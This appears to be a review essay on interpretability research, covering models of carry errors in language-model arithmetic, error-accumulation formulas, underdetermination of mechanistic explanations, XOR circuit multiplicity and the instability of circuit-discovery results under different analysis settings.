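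Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead to decide whether to carry. If that column adds up to 8 or less, there can't be a carry, and if it adds up to 10 or more, there must be one. If it adds up to 9, the model guesses. This rule has no adjustable numbers, and it predicts that about half of the model's answers to problems like 147 + 255 should start with the wrong digit.

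The explanation was tested on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time. The predicted accuracy on the first digit was 97.4%, because only one of the 19 possible column sums, 9, is ambiguous, and the models should guess correctly on half of those problems. They scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. But the prediction treats the 19 sums as equally common. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so the rule should be right about 95% of the time. Three of the four scores were higher than that, which suggests that the models usually do better than a coin flip when the column adds up to 9.

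The better evidence comes from five sets of 100 problems, sorted by type of carry. Both models did well on the three sets where looking one column ahead is enough, but struggled with the first digit on the two sets where the next column adds up to 9.

### A carry with noise

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. They call this quantity the carry potential. If the columns to the right of a digit add up to $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on, starting with the nearest, the potential is

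$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

For the first digit of 147 + 255, it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, and rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. The noisy quantization model assumes that the language model's estimate is slightly off, by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$:

$$\hat c = \lfloor \Phi + \varepsilon \rfloor, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

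The carry is wrong if the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. If $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$, the probability of a mistake is

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The first term is the risk of losing a carry and the second is the risk of adding an extra one.

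Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.05. At a fractional part of 0.05, the potential is one standard deviation above a whole number. $Q(1)$ is 0.159 and the other term is negligible, so the model should be wrong about 16% of the time. At a fractional part of 0.5, the nearest whole number is ten standard deviations away and the predicted error rate is practically zero. The predicted error rate therefore peaks when the potential is a whole number, falls steeply on either side, and is nearly flat in between.

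Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, with 10,000 problems that each added three ten-digit numbers. The model always wrote its most probable digit, so the "noise" stands for everything that differs between problems with the same carry potential, rather than randomness in sampling. The 16% is therefore the predicted error rate across such problems, and it doesn't directly describe the next-token distribution on any one of them.

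The best fit had a noise level of about 0.05 and an R² of 0.80. It covered only off-by-one digit errors, but these made up 93% of the mistakes in a later experiment. On Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, the R² was about 0.7. The noise level is a free parameter, and it rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. Wen and colleagues suggest that more numbers dilute the model's attention, but the formula doesn't predict the increase.

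### Which account do the mistakes support?

The lookahead rule would also produce bathtub-shaped error curves. When a model adds three numbers, a carry of up to 2 can arrive from further right, so the rule can get the carry wrong only when the next column adds up to 8, 9, 18 or 19. In those cases, the carry potential is within 0.2 of a whole number. A plot of errors against potential would show peaks around the whole numbers and no mistakes in between, much like the plot that Wen and colleagues present as support for their model.

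The two accounts disagree more clearly on individual problems. For the first digit of these sums, with a noise level of 0.05, they predict the following error rates:

| Problem | Sum of the tens column | Carry potential | Noisy carry | One-column lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 + 250 | 9 | 0.90 | 2% | 50% |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 1.02 | 34% | 50% |
| 150 + 250 | 10 | 1.00 | 50% | 0% |

Neither group reports this comparison, although a few hundred problems like the first and third would be enough for it.

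They also predict different numbers of mistakes overall. With three numbers to add, noise of 0.05 gives an average error rate of 4% per digit. The lookahead rule gives 10%, since a fifth of columns add up to one of the ambiguous sums and half the guesses are wrong. If mistakes in different columns are independent, we can work out how often the whole answer should be right. Wen and colleagues report the actual rates as the starting point for an experiment on correcting errors:

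| Model | Fitted noise | Whole answer right: noisy carry | Lookahead | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 10 digits | 0.05 | 66% | 35% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 10 digits | 0.07 | 56% | 35% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B, 12 digits | 0.05 | 60% | 28% | 56% |

The noisy carry comes close for Qwen3-8B but is far off for the two smaller models, and the opposite is true of the lookahead rule. For Qwen3-4B, the fitted curve implies fewer than half as many wrong answers as the model gave. Unless the two experiments differed in a way that Wen and colleagues don't mention, the curve's peaks are in the right places but are too low or too narrow.

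### Looking for the carry inside the model

Wen and colleagues also looked for the carry potential in the model's activations. They took problems in which the current column's sum ended in 3, so that a carry of 1 gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2 gives the digit 5. In the last layer, they calculated the average activation for each of these two groups and the direction from one average to the other. They then pushed the activations of four problems along this direction until the model's answer changed:

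| Carry potential | Right digit | Model's digit | Push needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |

As predicted, problems near the boundary needed smaller pushes. But the two groups differ in the answer as well as in the carry. In the last layer, a push from "4" towards "5" will tend to make "5" more likely whether or not the direction is related to carrying, and the model probably gave its wrong digits only slightly more probability than the correct ones before the push. A more convincing test would apply the same push to problems with a different column sum, where an extra carry should change a 7 into an 8.

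Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from activations, give more specific results. Wen and colleagues recomputed each digit from a column sum and a carry. They got 96.0% of digits right when they took the column sum from a probe and used the true carry, but only 90.5% when they used the true column sum and took the carry from a probe. The carry therefore seems to be the weak point, as both accounts of the mistakes predict.

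Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from plots and probes and that they haven't found the full circuit that does the addition. Their formula for the errors could be right even if no part of the model computes a carry potential.

### Coin flips

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) studied several larger models adding pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment, the model shifts one number by a few places before adding. In a close carry error, it carries when a column totals 9 or fails to carry when a column totals 10.

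For the close carries, they propose that the model gets each one wrong independently with probability $p$, so its chance of getting $n$ of them right is $(1-p)^n$. To test this, they selected problems with exactly 15 close carries, set $p$ for each model to match its overall error rate, and predicted where the first mistake would occur. If $p$ were 5%, the model would get 46% of these problems right. Its first mistake would be at the first close carry in 5% of problems and at the last one in 2.4%.

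The overall error rate matches automatically, but the positions of the mistakes could have contradicted the hypothesis, for example if one mistake made others more likely or if models became less accurate as the answer got longer. The predictions were often close, particularly for Gemma 3 27B, but several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry.

This supports the claim that the mistakes are independent, but it doesn't show that every close carry is equally risky. With noise of 0.05, the risk would be 50% for a potential at the boundary and 2% for one 0.1 away. As long as the potentials vary randomly from one close carry to the next, the first mistakes follow the same pattern as if every close carry had the average risk. The lookahead rule would also produce this pattern.

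The same data could probably distinguish between the hypotheses. Bie and colleagues include any incoming carry in a column's total, so a total of 10 can come from 5 + 5 or from 4 + 5 plus a carry. The lookahead rule allows mistakes only in the second case, while noise would cause them in both.

### Multiplication goes wrong differently

If models use a noisy estimate to carry when they add, they might do the same when they multiply, since long multiplication ends with an addition. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-2B with all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers. The best-fitting noise curve had an R² of −1.74, so a flat line at the mean would have fitted better.

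This could be because carries in multiplication are much larger. With three numbers to add, the carry potential is always below 3, but for 99 × 99 it reaches 17. The model's mistakes count against saving the hypothesis by letting the noise grow with the size of the carry. Across a larger set of 16,991 problems, Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of these cases the wrong and right digits were both even or both odd. Random wrong digits would do this about 44% of the time. An off-by-one error always switches between even and odd, so at most 7.3% of these mistakes can be off by one. Larger noise wouldn't explain this pattern, because it would shift the carry by odd amounts about as often as by even ones.

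Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents whether a digit is even or odd more reliably than it represents the digit itself. Other studies have found that language models represent numbers partly as waves with different periods, and a wave with period 2 would carry this information. Bolton and colleagues haven't looked for such a wave inside the model, and they list that as future work. The mistakes in the highest columns of the longest products look more like those in addition. In the ten-thousands column, 64% of mistakes are off by one, and in the hundred-thousands column, 85% are.

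The pattern also varies between models. Qwen3.5-0.8B was slightly more accurate than Qwen3.5-2B (60.8% against 56.4%), but only 69.5% of its wrong tens digits had the same parity as the correct digit. For Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, the share was no higher than chance. The mistakes of the two Qwen3.5 models suggest that they multiply somewhat differently, despite their similar accuracy.

### One formula for many tasks

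Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, try to predict how accuracy falls as a repetitive task gets longer, without specifying an algorithm for each task. They imagine a perfect model and treat the real one as a slightly inaccurate copy. Its output differs from the perfect one by an error that can point in $q$ directions. The size of the error in each direction is normally distributed, with a variance of $\sigma^2c^{2\alpha}$, where $c$ is the length of the task. The answer is wrong if the largest error made along the way exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The accuracy is then

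$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^{2\alpha}}\right), \qquad r = \frac{q\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the incomplete gamma function, and the expression is the probability that $q$ squared normal errors add up to less than the squared threshold. The exponent $\alpha$ depends on how errors from different tokens combine. The typical error grows in proportion to the length ($\alpha = 1$) if the token errors are correlated and point in the same direction, and with the square root of the length ($\alpha = ½$) if they are uncorrelated and partly cancel. Raju and Netrapalli set $\alpha$ to 1, which leaves $r$ and $q$ to fit. For $q = 2$, the formula simplifies to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$.

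They tested it on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear functions, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed method, binary addition and multiplication. They fitted $r$ and $q$ separately for each model and task, and the curve matched the accuracy well in most of the 24 combinations. A simpler formula, in which every output token has the same independent chance of being wrong, did not fit well.

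*AI-rithmetic* found that mistakes are independent of each other, which seems to conflict with accuracy falling faster with length than a constant risk per digit would allow. But both results could be right. *AI-rithmetic* looked at where mistakes fall in problems with a fixed number of close carries. If the risk per digit rises with the length of the problem, mistakes could be independent within each problem while accuracy still falls that fast.

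The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different algorithms for different lengths. They wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and made the model split the numbers into digits, pair them up and carry step by step. Accuracy then followed the formula. This fits their explanation, but the new prompt did more than make the algorithm consistent. Bie and colleagues found that most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's addition mistakes were misalignments, and writing the digits in pairs should prevent many of those.

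### The same curve from different mechanisms

Even where the formula fits, it doesn't show how the errors arise. Raju and Netrapalli also fitted the curves with $\alpha$ set to ½, and the average misfit was 0.49, the same as with $\alpha$ set to 1. The table shows why the two are hard to tell apart. It uses invented parameters, with $q = 2$ and $r = 0.001$ for correlated errors and $q = 6$ and $r = 0.029$ for uncorrelated ones:

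| Length of task | Accuracy, correlated errors | Accuracy, uncorrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 92% | 89% |
| 30 | 67% | 67% |
| 40 | 46% | 48% |
| 50 | 33% | 34% |
| 100 | 10% | 9% |

The largest gap is three percentage points. Raju and Netrapalli usually ran 200 prompts at each length, so the margin of error is about four points when accuracy is near 90% and seven when it is near 50%. Uncorrelated errors grow more slowly with length, but a larger $q$ makes the curve steeper, which makes the difference hard to see.

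They prefer correlated errors because the fitted values of $q$ are then small enough to read as the number of plausible wrong directions. In the chain of linear functions, for example, each result is a whole number from −9 to 9, so there should be at most 19 plausible answers at each step, and the fitted values ranged from 1 to 14. With uncorrelated errors, the values were larger and had no obvious meaning. This is a reasonable way to choose between two equally good fits, but the reading doesn't always work. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition by the prescribed method, $q$ was 0.56, which is too low because an error requires at least one wrong direction.

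The best fit had an $\alpha$ of 0.74 and an average misfit of 0.48. Raju and Netrapalli take this to mean that the errors are partly correlated on average, but the difference between 0.48 and 0.49 is too small to show that. More prompts might distinguish the curves, although a different assumption about the distribution of errors could make them hard to distinguish again. Measuring how errors in attention grow with the length of the task would be a more direct test, and researchers could do this in DeepSeek R1 because its weights are public.

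## Can a wrong mechanism give the right probabilities?

In Raju and Netrapalli's study, two different assumptions about how errors build up gave almost the same accuracy curve. More data might distinguish between those two assumptions, but some mechanisms give exactly the same output for every input, so no amount of output data can distinguish between them.

Two short programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* in different ways. One adds them one at a time, and the other multiplies *n* by *n* + 1 and halves the result. When *n* is 100, both give 5,050. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell which program is running, no matter how many values of *n* they test. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits two or more incompatible theories.

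Comparing next-token probabilities can rule out more competing explanations than comparing top answers. For example, the clock and pizza algorithms give the same answer to every sum, but their logits differ. Still, more than one algorithm could compute any given set of probabilities. In principle, a table listing a model's next-token distribution for every possible text would match the model perfectly. We can't rule out the table from the model's outputs, but we can from its size, because the table would be far too big to fit inside the model.

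### Three levels of explanation

David Marr (1982) argued that we fully understand an information-processing device only when we can explain it at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds prices. Addition is the right operation because buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't change the bill, and returning an item should cancel its price. At the level of algorithm and representation, the register might use decimal digits and carry from right to left. At the level of implementation, it uses gears or transistors. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same algorithm, implemented differently.

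The same levels apply to a language model that answers "Who loves pie?":

| Level | Question | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the model compute, and why? | It gives the name linked to pie, because that predicts the text well |
| Algorithmic | How does it compute this? | It finds the clause number, then fetches the name |
| Implementation | Which parts do the work? | Certain attention heads in the middle layers carry out these steps |

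A hypothesis's correct predictions of a model's probabilities support a claim about what the model computes. They are weaker evidence about the algorithm it uses and almost no evidence about the components that implement it. Marr described these three levels as only loosely connected, with a wide choice at each one.

Behaviour can still rule out an algorithm. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for how the brain combines the images from both eyes to see depth. Experiments on human vision showed that the first was wrong and provided the best evidence that the second was roughly right. But a third algorithm with the same strengths and weaknesses as the second would have matched those results too.

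Ku, Campbell and colleagues argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) that the computational level is a good place to start with language models, because people choose the training objective and so know exactly what it is. A model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is common in text. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, its accuracy was 97% if the answer was 30 but 17% if the answer was 29, which people write less often. We can predict the direction of this difference from the training objective without any hypothesis about how GPT-4 counts.

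Researchers disagree about which level of analysis circuits belong to. Ku and colleagues put them at the level of implementation, while *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that recent methods also let researchers study a trained model's representations and algorithms. A mechanistic explanation includes claims at both levels.

### Predicting a network without its weights

One of the best examples of an accurate prediction with no mechanism concerns in-context learning, in which a model uses the earlier part of a text to improve its predictions of the rest. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers on three kinds of task in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). In the simplest, each training sequence lists the colours of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, with every ball put back before the next draw. The network has to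 predict the next colour.

Wurgaft and colleagues compare the network with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor averages the colour mixtures of all the training urns, weighting each urn by how likely it is to have produced the balls drawn so far. The generalizing predictor doesn't use the training urns and treats every possible mixture as equally likely at the start. Its predictions are the colour proportions you get by adding one imaginary ball of each colour to the balls drawn so far.

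Suppose two training urns contain red and blue balls, with 60% red in the first and 10% in the second. After four reds in a row, the first urn is about 1,300 times as likely as the second, so the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.60. The generalizing predictor adds one red and one blue to the four observed reds, making five reds out of six balls, and gives red a probability of 0.83.

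The hypothesis is that the network's prediction $h$ is a weighted average of the memorizing prediction $M$ and the generalizing prediction $G$:

$$h = p\,M + (1-p)\,G$$

With a weight $p$ of 0.7, the predicted probability of red is 0.67. The weight depends on how long the network has trained and how many urns there are:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

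This is Bayes's rule written with logarithms. The first term is the evidence for memorizing, where $N$ is the number of training steps and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training data. The second term is an initial preference for simplicity. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the two predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data as far as they could. The memorizing predictor has to store every urn, so it becomes more complex as urns are added.

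Of the three fitted parameters, $\alpha$ makes the evidence grow more slowly than the number of training steps. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, four times as many steps would provide only twice as much evidence. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly complexity counts against a predictor, and $\gamma$ scales the evidence.

Early in training, the simpler generalizing predictor has most of the weight. Evidence for memorizing then builds up, and the network gradually loses its ability to handle new urns. This change takes longer when there are more urns.

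### How well the formula predicts

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers to the network's predictions at some combinations of training time and number of tasks, then tested the formula on others. They repeated this for 72 setups with different network widths, sequence lengths and task sizes. The average scores were:

| Task | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² | 0.97 |
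| Classification | Agreement | 0.92 |
| Urns | Rank correlation | 0.97 |

They got these results without using the networks' weights. The scores aren't directly comparable, though. Rank correlation is also a lenient measure because it uses only the order of the values, so predictions of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 have a perfect rank correlation with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

They also measured how close each network's predictions were to each of the two predictors. The formula's weight $p$ correlated with this measurement at 0.98 or 0.99 on all three tasks. The two quantities are not fully independent, because they had already fitted the formula to the same networks' predictions.

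The new predictions are better evidence. First, the formula implies that a network trained on very many tasks will still drift slowly towards memorizing. An earlier study had concluded that such networks only move towards generalizing, but Wurgaft and colleagues looked for the drift and found it. Second, behaviour changed fastest where the two predictors have equal weight, as the formula implies.

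The third prediction is the number of training steps at which the two predictors become equally important, which comes from setting $\eta$ to zero:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the fraction in brackets would quadruple the training time. Training time should therefore grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The networks' training times followed the predicted curve well except at the last two points, where they were longer than predicted. These tests partly meet Roberts and Pashler's demand for predictions that could have failed, particularly the first, which contradicted a published claim.

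### What the formula leaves open

Wurgaft and colleagues believe that the formula's accurate predictions are evidence that it is faithful, but they acknowledge that they don't explain how the network weighs the two predictors when it processes a sequence. The formula can therefore be faithful only as an account of what the network computes and why training leads it to compute that. Ku and colleagues likewise discuss this work under the computational level.

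In the urn task, even a perfect fit to a network's probabilities wouldn't show which algorithm the network uses. One network could compute the memorizing and generalizing predictions separately and then average them. Because both predictions depend only on how many balls of each colour have appeared, another network could count the colours and convert the counts directly into a probability with a single learned function, without computing either prediction separately. Both networks would give red a probability of 0.67 after four reds, and they would agree after every other sequence too.

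Earlier studies found that networks use induction heads on classification tasks like the one in this study. The one-layer transformer in the urn task never learns induction heads, yet the same formula for the weight fits both tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reasonably count this as an advantage over mechanistic accounts, which apply only where a particular mechanism exists. But when a formula fits networks with different mechanisms, we can't use it to tell which mechanism a network has.

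### Four algorithms and a shuffled sequence

Output tests can still narrow the choice if researchers pick the right inputs. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A network can predict the next state with any of four algorithms. It can count how often each state appears or how often each state follows another, and then either use those counts to find the training chains that the sequence most resembles or predict directly from the counts.

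Park and colleagues shuffled the input to find out which tally a network uses. In the sequence A, B, A, B, A, B, the two states are equally common, but every B except the last is followed by A. Shuffling the sequence to A, A, B, B, A, B changes the tally of pairs but not the tally of states. If a network's predictions get much worse after shuffling, it must have been using the order of the states. Testing the network on chains that weren't in its training data shows whether it relies on the training chains.

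This sort of test rules out whole groups of algorithms without access to the weights, but it doesn't distinguish among those that remain, such as two ways of counting the same pairs.

Park and colleagues matched the networks' next-token probabilities using a weighted mix of the four algorithms, with a KL divergence of approximately zero. But they fitted the weights separately for each combination of training time and number of chains. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate that this approach would need over 900 fitted parameters for many of their own setups, where their formula needs three. A mix of the four algorithms can therefore describe each network, but only the formula predicts how the mix will change.

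### Choosing the rule after seeing the answer

Nguyen's N-gram rules, which are based on counts in the training data, are a different case because it's unclear which function they describe. An explanation of what a model computes has to give one output for each input. Nguyen's full set of rules, which uses up to seven tokens of context, gives up to 378 outputs per input. His figures of 79% and 68% depend on choosing among them afterwards.

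He also tested a single rule fixed in advance: find the longest run of recent tokens that occurs in the training data, up to seven, and predict whatever usually came next. The table compares its agreement with the transformer's top token to the results of choosing afterwards:

| Choice of rule | Children's stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance: longest run of recent tokens | 56.7% | 43.9% |
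| Afterwards, from runs of recent tokens | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Afterwards, from rules that can also skip tokens | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Afterwards, from all rules, including those with wildcards | 78.9% | 67.7% |

The first two rows use the same kind of rule, so the difference of about nine percentage points comes entirely from choosing the rule after seeing the transformer's answer. The later rows add other kinds of rules, some of which may capture something real about the transformer. But the additions also give the analyst more chances to find a match.

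Nguyen points out that enough rules would make top-token agreement meaningless. If each token in the vocabulary had a rule that gave it a probability of 1, some rule would always match the model's top token, and the agreement would always be 100%. Comparing whole distributions would reveal the problem, because a rule that puts all its probability on one token is a poor match for a model that splits its probability between two.

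For this reason, Nguyen also measured total variation distance. When he chose rules to minimize it, it averaged 0.27 on the stories and 0.39 on Wikipedia, so even the best available rule put more than a quarter of the probability on the wrong tokens on average.

Nguyen is therefore right to call his results a description rather than an explanation. Only his fixed rule makes predictions in advance, so its scores of 56.7% and 43.9% are the fairer measures of how well a simple theory of this kind predicts a transformer's output.

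### Counting the rival explanations

Nobody can list all the explanations that fit a large model. To make the explanations countable, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR. One works out "A or B" and "A and B", then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another works out "A but not B" and "B but not A", then outputs 1 if either is true.

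| Inputs A and B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms give the same outputs, but an interchange intervention should distinguish them. If we copy the value of "B but not A" from the run on 1, 0 into the run on 0, 1, the output of the algorithm that uses this value changes from 1 to 0. The other algorithm uses "A or B" and "A and B", which have the same values in both runs, so copying either one changes nothing.

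Méloux and colleagues examined a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They listed every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations, and found 536 per circuit on average. That makes about 45,500 explanations of how the network computes XOR.

Next, they started from two algorithms and searched the network for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values, testing the candidates with interchange interventions. They found 159 placements with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm. So in this network, even a perfect score under intervention wasn't enough to identify the algorithm or its location.

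The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The median network had 38 labelled circuits when each hidden layer had two neurons, and 910,000 when each had five. The median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had only one placement.

### How much do the counts prove?

These counts may overstate the problem for token probabilities. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right answers, 0 or 1, even if its raw outputs were far from the network's. Comparing probabilities would have eliminated some of the 85. Many circuits may also differ only by a connection that hardly matters. Interchange interventions are also easier to pass on XOR because there are fewer of them. Apart from small random noise, XOR has only four inputs, which make 16 pairs to test, compared with a million for the sum of three numbers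 from 1 to 10.

Larger networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several gates at once had fewer, up to about four gates, perhaps because a network with more to do has less spare capacity for alternatives. Language models are much larger and also have far more to do, so we can't extrapolate from these counts. But Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

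Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't reliably solve the problem either. It would remove many candidates, but in these experiments more than one remained. A trained network also may not use the smallest circuit that would work.

### Trying to separate two XOR circuits

In 2026, other researchers tested whether finer measurements could single out one circuit. They trained an even smaller XOR network, with two hidden layers of two neurons, and again found several circuits that gave all the right answers. Some had the same number of connections but were wired differently. The two best candidates were circuits 34 and 44.

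The researchers first added noise to the inputs. For the input 0, 0, the logits of circuit 44 seemed closer to the full network's, but circuit 34 gave the same final answer as the network more often. They then tried inputs far outside the training range, such as 0 and 10, but these didn't separate the two circuits either. When they trained another network almost without noise, one circuit did better on noisy inputs and a different one did better on distant inputs. The ranking depended on the test, and the researchers could not tell from the outputs which test to prefer.

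They then changed activations inside the network. If a circuit is a good explanation, changing one of its neurons should have the same effect on the circuit as on the full network, and changing a neuron outside the circuit should have little effect on the full network's output.

| Changed neuron | Normal activation values | Extreme activation values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | Circuit 34 matched the network slightly better | Most circuits passed |
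| Outside the circuit | Both circuits passed | All circuits failed |

On average, circuit 34 did better, so the interventions distinguished between circuits that the outputs could not. But the researchers weren't convinced that it was the right explanation, and the table gives good reason for doubt. Extreme values inside the circuit probably pushed the neurons to the flat part of their response curve, where differences between circuits disappear. Extreme values outside the circuit are an unfair test, because almost any neuron connected to the output will change the output if pushed far enough. The remaining evidence is one small difference under normal conditions in one network.

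It is also possible that neither circuit is right. The full network has only four hidden neurons and may use all of them, in which case any smaller circuit is only an approximation.

### Does it matter which explanation is right?

One reply is that several explanations may be equally good for a given purpose. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics: the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe a system differently but predict the same motions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, a researcher who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation.

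This is true of some of the work above. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicts when a network will start to memorize, regardless of whether the network computes two predictions or converts its counts directly into a single prediction. Nguyen's rules led him to a test for overfitting, in which training stops when the network starts getting worse at predicting from short pieces of its own training text. The test doesn't require knowing how the network uses that text.

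But the comparison with physics is limited, because two explanations of a network can predict the same outputs but different effects of changing it. Suppose an engineer wants to remove what the urn network memorized about its training urns but keep its ability to predict from the balls it has been shown. If a separate part computes the memorizing prediction, removing that part could leave the generalizing prediction of 0.83 for red, but if the network converts its counts directly into 0.67, there is no such part to remove.

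## Would two analysts reach the same explanation?

If several explanations fit the same behaviour, separate analyses can arrive at different ones. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites the two peer-reviewed papers that explained the rearrangement networks before Wu and colleagues did. The two papers contradicted each other. Wu and colleagues found that both had described individual neurons correctly but hadn't explained precisely how the neurons work together. According to Lan and colleagues, the papers' methods also differed too much for a direct comparison, so a reader who had only those papers couldn't have resolved the contradiction.

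### Seven choices, thousands of circuits

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often analysts would disagree if they studied the same model with the same tool but different settings. The motive is legal, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documentation that covers the system's general logic. A circuit could supply part of this documentation, but the filing would be of little use if a second competent analyst would have filed an incompatible explanation.

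The model is GPT-2 small, and the task is Wang and colleagues' indirect-object task. Mahale varied seven choices, using only options from published implementations:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| What the search uses to judge a connection's importance | 7 |
| What replaces an ablated activation | 7 |
| How to alter the prompts that supply replacements | 4 |
| How to score a circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 |
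| Version of the prompt | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the sample of prompts | 5 |

Two of the ablations don't use altered prompts, so these options combine into 18,480 specifications instead of 23,520. One of the search options crashed every time, which left 15,840. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run, including that 20% disagreement would count as instability.

For each specification, a fixed program turned the circuit into a short claim. The claim states whether the circuit lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. A language model could have written more natural claims, but then some of the disagreement would have come from the model writing them.

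In 8,279 cases, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 specifications gave these claims:

| Claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.1% |
| Late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 8.7% |
| Late layers, distributed | 6.5% |
| Early layers, sparse | 6.3% |
| Four other claims | 9.0% |

The flip rate is the chance that two specifications picked at random give different claims:

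$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of specifications that give claim $c$, and $N$ is the total number of specifications. The chance that two specifications both give the most common claim is about 0.411 × 0.411, or 0.17. With the corresponding figures for the other eight claims added, the chance of agreement is 0.27, so the flip rate is 73.2%. The highest possible rate with nine claims is 88.9%.

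The two leading claims also contradict each other, since one attributes the behaviour to early layers and the other to late layers. Another set of claims, meant for people affected by the system's decision, is about which part of the input mattered. Even the simplest version, which has only two possible values, flipped for 39.5% of pairs.

These rates describe analysts who choose their settings at random. Real analysts tend to copy each other's defaults, which would make them agree more often without making them more likely to be right.

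### How much of the disagreement is about size?

The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, out of 32,491 in the model. Circuit size depends on the seven choices, though it isn't one of them, and it has a large effect on the results.

All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections led to the same claim. It must be "early layers, distributed", because the only other claim with that many circuits describes sparse ones. So two-thirds of the circuits behind the leading claim contain almost a third of the model. A small circuit in the late layers could also be accurate if it contains only the last steps of the same computation, so the circuits may be compatible even though the claims, as written, contradict each other.

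Size also affects the overlap between two circuits, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. In 47% of pairs, one circuit had at least 25 times as many connections as the other, so their overlap couldn't have exceeded 4% even if the larger circuit had contained every connection in the smaller one. The median overlap of 4% is therefore not strong evidence that the circuits are largely unrelated.

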